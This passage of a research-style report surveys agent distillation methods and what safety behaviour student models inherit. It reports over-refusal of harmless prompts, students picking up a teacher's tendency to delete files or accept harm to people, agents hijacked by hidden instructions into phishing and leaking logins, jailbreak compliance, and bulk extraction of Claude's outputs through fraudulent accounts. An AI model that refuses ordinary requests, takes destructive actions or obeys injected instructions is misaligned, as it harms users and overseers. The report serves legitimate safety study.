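All of the team's SFT experiments started from Qwen3, which dates from 2025, but Alibaba had released Qwen3.5 by the time they published. The team tested Qwen3.5 without further training. The 9B version scored 42.7% on the seven benchmarks, about two points below OpenThinkerAgent-32B, which is more than three times its size. The 27B version scored 57.8%, 13 points above OpenThinkerAgent-32B. *ReTerm* also reports that Qwen3.5-9B, without further training, scores far higher than Qwen3-32B on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

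The team acknowledges that it used only Qwen3 as the base model, so its experiments cannot show how much the same trajectories would improve a stronger model. If most of the gain came from learning to work in a harness, a model that already does this well would gain less.

Later work on Qwen3.5 is encouraging. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained the 27B version on 32,000 examples and raised its Terminal-Bench 2.0 score from 41.6% to 52.8%. It also tested the older students OpenThinkerAgent-32B and Nemotron-Terminal-32B on EvoCode-Bench v2, which neither had trained for. Both scored 0% on one of the benchmark's two measures, where Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.3% before the new training and 20.1% after it. On the other measure, the older students scored 19.7% and 13.7%, respectively, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 67.8% before the new training.

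## On-policy distillation, hidden reasoning and teacher-written tools

SERA, Nemotron-Terminal and OpenThinkerAgent all learned by copying finished transcripts. With this method, a student's own mistakes lead to situations its teacher never encountered, and this weakness matters more as tasks get longer.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is

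P = pⁿ

With 99% reliability per step, that comes to 82% over 20 steps but only 37% over 100.

Real agents can do better because they can reverse many of their errors. A coding agent that breaks a test can read the failure message and undo the edit. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps are fatal, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises to about 90%.

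Errors aren't independent either. One mistake makes the next more likely, so the formula overestimates how well a distilled student will do. The student needs practice recovering from mistakes, and a teacher that rarely makes them provides few examples of recovery.

### Grading the student's own attempts

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach, since the player learns who won but not which move decided the game. SFT on a teacher's transcripts is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having an expert grade each of the beginner's own moves.

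The procedure has four steps:

1. The student attempts a task, and the training software records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the finished attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens in the same context. It writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass.
3. Each token yₜ gets a reward, rₜ = log π_T(yₜ | y₍<t₎) − log π_S(yₜ | y₍<t₎), where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_S the student's.
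4. An RL update makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 1%, the reward is log(0.01/0.6), or −4.1. If both gave it 90%, the reward is zero. Averaged over text that the student samples, the rewards add up to the negative of the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = E[Σₜ log π_S(yₜ | y₍<t₎) − log π_T(yₜ | y₍<t₎)], with y drawn from π_S

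Maximising the reward therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's behaviour in the situations the student actually reaches.

In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a small Qwen model gets a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. It does the arithmetic and misses that the ice melts. The larger model's heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that start the wrong line of thought. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from the earlier tokens. An RL reward would have penalized the whole attempt without indicating where the mistake was.

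The second step needs the teacher's probabilities. *SODA* (2026) notes that the APIs of closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude return only text. This rules them out as teachers for this form of on-policy distillation, which favours open-weight models.

### Results that favoured the method

Alibaba's Qwen team supplied the figures that made on-policy distillation popular. Their student model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT. From there, RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to create the teacher.

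Thinking Machines Lab tried something similar with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 OpenThoughts prompts brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, and 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure assumes the SFT data already exists, and the higher one includes the compute the teacher would use to generate it. Both are extrapolations, since the lab did not run the larger SFT job.

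In a separate experiment, the lab trained a model with RL and then distilled the result back into the starting model. The distilled model matched the RL-trained one in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps and with 50 to 100 times less compute than RL had used.

### Several teachers for one student

In 2026 the large developers adopted on-policy distillation mainly to combine several specialist models into one student. Training a single model with RL on mathematics, then code, then tool use tends to weaken the earlier skills, so developers train a separate specialist for each subject. During distillation, the student answers each prompt and the specialist for that subject scores the student's tokens.

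*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, named the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that use it. It also notes that the teachers are usually no bigger than the student, because they are copies of the same base model given extra RL in one subject. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve such specialists with 250 billion parameters each. They could not all fit on the accelerators at once, so the team kept one loaded and swapped in the others as needed.

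*MOPD* (2026) reports that, in tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the student closed 91% to 95% of the gap to its teacher in every subject, and that the method beat the next best way of combining skills by 5.5 points on a normalised scale. It also finds that training is stable only if the teachers share the student's origin. The method's advantage may depend on how well developers tune the alternatives. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which well-tuned SFT-style distillation did equally well, and averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gain.

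### The November 2026 comparison with RL

None of this shows that a small developer should prefer on-policy distillation from a stronger outside model to RL. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly at Salesforce in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*. GRPO is a common form of RL in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and training favours those that score above the average.

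They counted arithmetic operations (FLOPs). For a student with Nₛ parameters and a teacher with N_t, the costs per generated token are roughly

RL: 10Nₛ
On-policy distillation: 10Nₛ + 2N_t

Training a student with 1.7 billion parameters with RL takes 17 billion operations per token. Having a teacher with 32 billion parameters grade each token adds 64 billion, which brings the total to almost five times as much compute. The teacher's grades have to be informative enough to justify the extra compute.

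With Qwen3 teachers of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, RL gave the 1.7B student higher accuracy at every compute budget on the main math dataset. The team then sorted the problems by difficulty. In the group where the student failed all 32 of its trial attempts and the teacher usually succeeded, RL still did better on problems of the same kind, though it should have been weakest there because it learns nothing from a group of failures. Results on separate contest problems were more mixed, with distillation reaching the higher peak in three of the eight difficulty groups. Oddly, the teacher did badly in those three groups.

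On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, RL took a 4B student to 46.4%. Distillation peaked at 36.7% with the 8B teacher, after about 76 times as much compute, and at 28.7% with the 32B teacher, after about 115 times as much. Students of outside teachers also tended to write longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit.

Liu and colleagues varied nine aspects of the setup, and RL outperformed distillation whenever both methods used the same settings. Distillation won only when they cut it to one attempt per prompt while RL kept eight, and then only on math, not on code or mixed subjects.

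Thinking Machines Lab's most striking figure held up, however. When the teacher was an RL-trained copy of the student, distillation reached the same accuracy as RL with one-fiftieth of the compute. This is useful for combining several subjects in one model, but pointless for a single subject, because the developer already has the RL-trained model. Merging two specialists added 5.2% to the compute used to train them, and training and merging them together took 42% less compute than training one model on both subjects with RL. When the team instead used a single outside 8B teacher for four subjects, the student's accuracy collapsed to 0% in all of them.

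*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a likely explanation. It finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already encountered in training. An RL-trained copy of the student meets both conditions, while a stronger outside model may meet only the second.

The conflict with Qwen's figures is harder to explain. Qwen measured GPU-hours, while the Salesforce experiments counted operations. Counting operations overstates how long the teacher's grading takes, because grading runs efficiently in parallel. But RL usually also reached higher accuracy in the Salesforce experiments, and the choice of unit can't account for that. Qwen's use of SFT beforehand can't either, because Liu and colleagues tried that too.

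Liu and colleagues tested only plain on-policy distillation, on math and programming problems rather than long agent tasks. *TurnOPD* (2026) finds that it wastes compute on the late turns of long tasks. *ToolOPD* (2026) reports that a version that also uses whether the attempt succeeded beats both RL and plain on-policy distillation on long tool-use tasks. Liu and colleagues accept that such changes could narrow the gap, but say that earlier claims of an advantage over RL did not compare the methods at equal FLOPs.

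### Teachers that show only their actions

Several methods try to bring on-policy training to closed teachers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a second model to tell the teacher's text from the student's, and rewards the student for text that passes as the teacher's. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) let the student ask a closed teacher for advice during a task, then use the successful exchanges to train the student to do such tasks without help.

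The teacher's missing reasoning is a further difficulty in training agents, as SERA's experiment with bare tool calls showed. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the teacher's actions as hints instead of as text to imitate.

They took successful trajectories from DeepSeek V3.1 and removed the reasoning. For each training task, they turned the shortest trajectory into a hint in one of three forms: the full tool calls, only the tool names, or a summary written by the student. In a retail task, for example, the hint might show that the teacher looked up the customer by email and then opened the order.

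The student then plays two roles. With the hint in its prompt, it can solve tasks that it would otherwise fail, and it produces its own reasoning along the way. Without the hint, it has to learn to behave in the same way. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, the model attempts the task without the hint, and training maximises

J = E[R] − β · KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | s, I))

R is the reward for completing the task, s is the task and the history so far, and I is the hint. The second term, weighted by β, is the reverse KL again, with the hinted student replacing the teacher. All the probabilities come from the developer's own model, so the developer doesn't need the ones a closed provider withholds.

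In the main method, π-Distill, the hinted version makes the attempts. Training rewards it for success and simultaneously makes the unhinted version more likely to produce the same successful attempts. A penalty keeps the two versions close, so that the hinted one doesn't learn behaviour the unhinted one can't imitate.

The tests used TravelPlanner, in which the agent plans a trip under constraints, and τ-bench, in which it serves simulated customers. The students trained on travel or retail tasks, and the airline tasks tested whether the retail training carried over. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B, and for π-Distill, each column gives the best of three settings.

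| Training | Travel | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| RL alone | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| SFT on actions, then RL | 31.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT on actions and reasoning, then RL | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| Hints, simpler method | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| Hints, π-Distill | 44.1% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| *DeepSeek V3.1* | 45.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |

With hints made only from actions, π-Distill beat the usual recipe even when that recipe had the teacher's full reasoning. Its lead on travel was large, and the student almost matched DeepSeek. On retail, the lead was two points, about the size of the variation between runs, and the student remained far behind its teacher. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so differences of a few points there mean little.

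The experiment simulates a closed teacher with DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, so that the team could compare the method against training on the real reasoning. The method also needs a student that can use a hint. DeepSeek's 8B distilled model failed every task even with one, so the team had to train it on the teacher's reasoning first. Qwen3-4B gained less than the 8B model, and on a set of unfamiliar search tasks it did best with the full reasoning. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore probably makes distillation harder for the smallest students, but much less so for somewhat larger ones.

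### Learning to recover from text alone

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), from Stanford and New York University, uses an even simpler approach that also works with closed models, because it doesn't need token probabilities. A student that has already had some SFT attempts a task, and the teacher takes over at a random point for a few steps. The student then trains on those steps by ordinary SFT, with its own earlier work as context. This shows it what a better agent would do in the situations the student gets itself into.

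The table compares this with collecting additional complete demonstrations from the teacher. Gains are relative to the best student trained only on complete demonstrations, and savings are reductions in the total cost of running the teacher.

| Tasks | Student | Steps by the teacher | Gain | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered by searching) | Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 0.5 points | 20.4% |
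| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev (terminal work) | Qwen3-8B | 3 | 5.4 points | 82.7% |
| ALFWorld (text-based household tasks) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Until the end | 1.1 points | 4.9% |

The terminal result matters most for agents. The new method used 1,520 demonstrations and 760 short continuations from GLM-4.6, and the best student trained only on complete demonstrations needed several times that teacher budget. But the test has only 70 tasks, so the true gain could be anywhere from under one point to ten. The ALFWorld gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

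On the terminal tasks, going from one teacher step to three added 7.8 points and raised the teacher's cost by 11%. Letting the teacher finish the task brought no clear benefit there or on HotpotQA, because the later steps again come from situations the teacher created.

The paper also supports the Salesforce team's doubts about on-policy distillation. On ALFWorld, where the teacher's probabilities were available, short continuations raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 71.5% to 77.2%, while on-policy distillation peaked at 72.9% and used about 15 times the GPU time. On HotpotQA, RL needed four to six times the resources to match the short continuations, although the comparison doesn't show which method would do better with more resources.

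Small agents also fail by getting stuck. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on GPT-4.1's trajectories and found that the models often repeated nearly the same failed search turn after turn. The team scored each turn from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the most similar earlier turn, and some students' scores approached 0.9. Repetition increased as models got smaller and attempts got longer.

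Their remedy has the student attempt each training task and then trains it to prefer the teacher's trajectory to its own. The size of the correction depends on a margin:

f = c · (½ · max(0, ΔS) + ½ · W)

Here c is a constant, ΔS is how much more repetitive the student was than the teacher, and W is 1 if the student's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. A wrong attempt with ΔS = 0.4 gets a margin of 0.7c. A correct attempt that is no more repetitive than the teacher's gets a margin of zero.

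This raised accuracy over SFT by 4.7 points on familiar kinds of task and 4.9 points on unfamiliar ones, averaged over eight students with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The agents also used 20.7% fewer tokens. Qwen3-4B reached 70.8% on HotpotQA, compared with GPT-4.1's 71.0%. Simply penalising repeated words while the model writes did not help, and a strong penalty made results worse.

Despite the method's name, measuring repetition accounts for the smaller part of its gain over SFT. When Cao and colleagues based the margin only on wrong answers, three students improved on SFT by 2.2 to 4.4 points. Adding the repetition score brought another 1.0 to 1.6 points. The agents had at most ten turns, far fewer than a long coding task needs.

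### Tools instead of training

A small model can also benefit from a stronger one when its parameters don't change. In their survey of agent distillation, Luo and colleagues distinguish knowledge stored in a model's parameters from knowledge stored in the harness or in reusable artifacts, such as memories and tools.

*AgentDistill* (Qiu, Juan and colleagues, 2025) gave small models tools written by a teacher agent. The teacher, which combined Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, wrote small programs while working through 100 examples from each of three benchmarks. The team kept programs that worked and came from successful attempts. A language model then rewrote each one for general use, grouped those with similar functions and merged each group into a single tool. For example, a program that looked for bright areas in a brain scan and another that analysed the left hemisphere became one tool with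 a setting for the region. The small models received the finished tools and decided when to call them.

PathVQA and SLAKE ask questions about medical images, and the Game of 24 asks the player to make 24 from four numbers.

| Benchmark | Tools | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1 | 34.3% → 82.7% | 72.7% → 79.7% | 21.7% → 64.0% | 99% |
| SLAKE | 13 | 61.0% → 68.3% | 61.0% → 67.7% | 49.3% → 59.3% | 66% |
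| PathVQA | 9 | 45.7% → 52.7% | 53.0% → 55.3% | 46.7% → 50.0% | 52% |

Qiu and colleagues say they evaluated the models on "the same dataset", which leaves open whether the test included the examples used to make the tools.

The largest gains came on tasks that a program can mostly solve. A computer can solve the Game of 24 by trying every combination, and all three models called the game's single tool every time. They still scored well below the teacher, so the weaker models must have made mistakes in using the tool or its results. On PathVQA, the models called a tool in only 24% to 58% of cases. The teacher's score there was one point lower than Qwen3-8B's score without tools, so there was little to distill from it.

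## What safety behaviour a student inherits

Providers argue that a model distilled without permission acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, calls such models "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks. The post gives no measurements to support this. OpenAI made much the same argument to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Both companies describe the loss as a side effect of distillation, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described it as the developer's choice. In a memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, he wrote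 that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models.

### What text can carry

Some safeguards are refusals, such as declining to help with a weapon. If the training text contains refusals, SFT trains the student to refuse too. Other safeguards are dispositions, such as reporting a failed test honestly or making a backup before deleting a file. Dispositions affect ordinary work, so they can show up in almost any trajectory. The remaining safeguards are outside the model: programs that screen requests and answers, identity checks on new accounts, and staff who look for abuse.

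Distillation changes only the student's parameters, so it can't pass on a filter or an account check. When a filter blocks an answer, the training data can include at most the refusal notice.

These outside protections can greatly change what a model will do. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers ran closed US models with their "system-level safeguards" disabled, because refusals would have hidden what the models were capable of. Anthropic's claim is true by definition for these protections, but it is equally true of authorised distillation and of any open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

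### Refusals

Most agent training data contains nothing to refuse. SERA's trajectories, for example, are edits to Python projects. A student trained on such data keeps its starting model's refusals or loses some of them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

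DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models are easier to study than most because their teacher, R1, is public. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 had an RL stage in which a separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, scored its answers for safety. DeepSeek documents no such training for the students. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the six students were 2.17% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content but gave fewer harmful responses.

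*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also has mixed results. Distilled reasoning models leaked private information in 5.1% of cases on one test, compared with 22.4% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But they produced stereotypes about twice as often, and they refused 32% of harmless prompts about ethics, compared with 0.5%.

Training a student on safe answers doesn't guarantee that it will be safe. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), students trained on safe responses from R1 still produced harmful ones. Some of R1's reasoning traces failed to identify the danger, were indecisive, or included harmful details before the safe answer, and SFT trains the student on the whole trace. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds a safety gap between teacher and student even when developers deliberately distil safety reasoning.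 Using a larger or more capable teacher did not reliably narrow the gap.

Refusals are also hard to transfer indirectly, because they depend on a condition that never occurs in ordinary data. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this with an artificial refusal behaviour. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing certain trigger words, then distilled them on data with no examples of that behaviour. The teachers refused at least 99% of the triggered requests. Students trained on the teachers' sampled answers refused about 1%, hardly more than before distillation. Students trained to match the teachers' token probabilities on the same prompts refused 57.5% on average.

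The probabilities therefore carry traces of the rule that are missing from sampled text, and customers of closed models get only the text. For refusals, this supports Anthropic's claim, but only roughly, because real safety refusals depend on what a request means rather than on trigger words.

### Subliminal learning

Broad tendencies can pass through text that has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their design:

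1. Instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Train a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

When the animal was a wolf, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The student was trained only on numbers, and a person reading them would have found nothing about wolves.

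Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally requires teacher and student to share a base model. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, suggest a possible reason. Distillation moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and two models with similar parameters may share behaviour that the training text never expresses. If so, the effect matters most when a company distils its own models, and less when a Qwen student is trained on text from Claude or GPT, which have different base models.

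The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues obtained it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's own weights and training a small set of additional ones. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. However, Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent effects in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them.

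Safety behaviour can pass through ordinary text in a similar way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the safeguards of two models to varying degrees and collected their answers to harmless prompts. They trained a fresh copy of each model on those answers, and a control copy on the original model's answers. Then they measured how often each model gave unsafe responses to 100 harmful prompts and computed the share of the damage that reached the student:

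τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

For the most heavily weakened Qwen2.5-7B, this gives (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61, and for Llama-2-7B it gives (33 − 2) / (97 − 1) = 0.32. Llama also seemed to have a threshold. When its teacher gave unsafe responses to 45% of the prompts, its student did so for only 5%, whereas a Qwen teacher at 59% produced a student at 25%.

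### An agent that deletes files

Dang and colleagues tested whether a dangerous habit passes from a teacher agent to its student. They trained the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or account was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "clean". The student, a fresh copy of Llama, was trained on the remaining plans.

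The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either delete something or take a reversible action. In a second test, it could investigate over several turns, and its actions took effect in a simulated environment. There were two control students, one whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks and one whose teacher was trained on the same 150 tasks with each deletion replaced by a reversible action.

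| Model | Destructive first action, single plan | Destructive first action, several turns | Attempts that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that some of the single-plan effect comes from distillation in general. The teachers' plans were very short, so the students learned to commit at once to an action, which was sometimes destructive. When the agents could look around first, the control students chose a destructive action almost as rarely as the untrained model did. The student of the deleting teacher still chose one in about a quarter of attempts.

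The size of the effect is uncertain. Three training runs of the same student gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the single-plan test. The rate for a Qwen student of the Llama teacher rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of its three runs fell below the starting rate. In a Terminal-Bench version of the experiment, the student chose unsafe file permissions in 2 of 26 tasks, which Dang and colleagues accept could be noise.

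A language model checked the filtered plans for any hint of deletion and removed 1 of 1,200, but students trained on the rest were no safer. The earlier filter may even have carried some of the signal, because it removed far more of the deleting teacher's plans than of the controls' and so changed which tasks remained. More reassuringly, the students nearly always complied when the instructions explicitly forbade destruction.

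### Caution across model families

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) is the most direct test of whether safety behaviour can pass to a student with a different base model. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept harm to people and one less willing. They gave all three models the same science and general reasoning questions and kept only the correct answers. They then trained students built on other base models, each on the answers of one of the three.

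The main test puts the model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often it avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting version as teacher | Original as teacher | Harm-avoiding version as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The teacher itself* | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

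Both students picked up their teachers' dispositions from correct answers to unrelated questions. IBM's Granite has a different base model from Qwen, so this transfer doesn't always require a shared base. Students of a Mistral teacher showed a weaker and less regular pattern. The choice of teacher made no consistent difference on two tests of refusing harmful requests, which fits the evidence that refusals transfer poorly.

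The students inherited caution as well as carelessness, which is a problem for the claim that distilled models lose their safeguards. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm significantly more often than the same models did before distillation. They also became more reluctant to take useful actions that risked damage only to property.

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words. Leaving those tokens out of the loss shrank the gap between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers by 29% for Qwen2.5 and 59% for Granite. Having another model paraphrase all the answers did not remove the gap. On-policy distillation also produced a gap, although the teachers wrote none of the text.

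The students in these experiments, like those of König and Dang and their colleagues, were trained with LoRA or similar small additions to the model. It is therefore unclear how much a student would inherit if training changed all its weights, as in the larger open agent projects.

### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The best-known safety figures for Chinese open-weight models come from a September 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. One test was agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow such instructions.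 In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so its tests did not include any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The tests fairly measure what a developer gets by downloading the model, but not everything DeepSeek does to protect its users.

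Later evaluations do not update these figures. CAISI's December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability and censorship, and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

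None of this shows that distillation caused the weaknesses. Outsiders don't know how much of these models' training data came from Claude or GPT. DeepSeek and Moonshot also chose their own pretraining text, safety training and release schedule, and R1's safety training may have been less thorough or less effective than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Some behaviour probably doesn't come from an American teacher at all. Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship, for example, differed by language, and the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. To isolate the effect of distillation, testers would need two versions of the same model, trained identically except for the teacher's text. Tang and Yen had such a comparison, but CAISI did not.

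### Safety when many developers build agents

A developer who follows one of the cheap recipes for coding agents should assume that the student keeps, at best, the refusals of its starting model. The student's disposition may also shift towards the teacher's, which a benchmark of bug fixes would not reveal. NVIDIA's terminal agents, for instance, learned from DeepSeek-V3.2, the successor to one of the models that CAISI found easy to hijack. It is an open question whether a student can inherit this weakness by training on a teacher's trajectories, but a developer could test a particular student for it.

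The evidence favours testing a student's behaviour over inspecting its training data. Testing can take little compute, as Dang and colleagues estimate that all their experiments would take about 24 hours on a single GPU. Ambiguous tasks are the most informative, since their student models behaved well when the rules were explicit.

Further safety training can make a student safer or less safe. Tang and Yen applied preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, to the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5 student. This raised its rate of avoiding harm from 31.0% to 39.3%, compared with 52.1% for the original teacher's student after the same training. SFT on safety data using the same prompts lowered the rate to 3.5% and made the student much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

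Developers can also use the harness to limit the damage a student can do, whatever safety behaviour it has inherited. An agent can't permanently delete a customer's account if the harness offers only a tool for suspending it.

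## The campaigns against Claude, GPT and Gemini, and the US response

Most of the open projects described so far used open-weight teachers, so they did not need a provider's permission. But the strongest agents of 2025 and 2026 were closed models. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that outsiders were collecting those models' outputs in bulk.

### What the providers reported

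Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it said operators affiliated with Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, includes both sets of figures.

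| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a rubric, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, orchestration |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

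To attribute the February campaigns, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

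Anthropic described these records but didn't publish them, so outsiders can't check the attributions. SCSP labels the counts as allegations by the provider. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. Still, a company would take a considerable risk by inventing details this specific about named competitors.

The purpose of the traffic is harder to establish. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and companies there reach it through resellers that pool many accounts and mix different customers' requests, so some of the exchanges may have come from programmers using Claude for their daily work. Anthropic thinks the traffic was for distillation because variants of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A single account might not look unusual. The Alibaba accounts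 averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is fewer than a coding agent can use to fix one bug.

OpenAI and Google gave fewer figures. According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*, OpenAI told the House committee on China in writing that it had evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and disguised methods. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, add that OpenAI believed Chinese actors were trying to recreate its whole training pipeline. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's February total.

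### Why agents were the main target

Anthropic calls agentic reasoning, tool use and coding Claude's most distinctive abilities, so a competitor had the most to gain from copying them. Good agent trajectories were also harder to find than long traces of mathematical reasoning, which anyone could by then generate with R1 or QwQ. Programmers publish their finished code, but rarely the searches, failed tests and corrections that led to it, so pretraining data contains few examples of that process. Coding tasks also come with tests, which let a developer filter the data or run RL on it automatically. An agent's commands also remain visible when its provider hides its reasoning.

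Wildeford and Bearman point out that acquiring a good coding agent also speeds up a company's work on its next model, because the agent can write training infrastructure, generate data and run evaluations.

### Answers, tasks and grades

The prompts that Anthropic describes had at least three different uses. Suppose a company wants an agent that handles refund requests.

It can collect answers. Claude handles thousands of requests, and the student learns from the transcripts by SFT.

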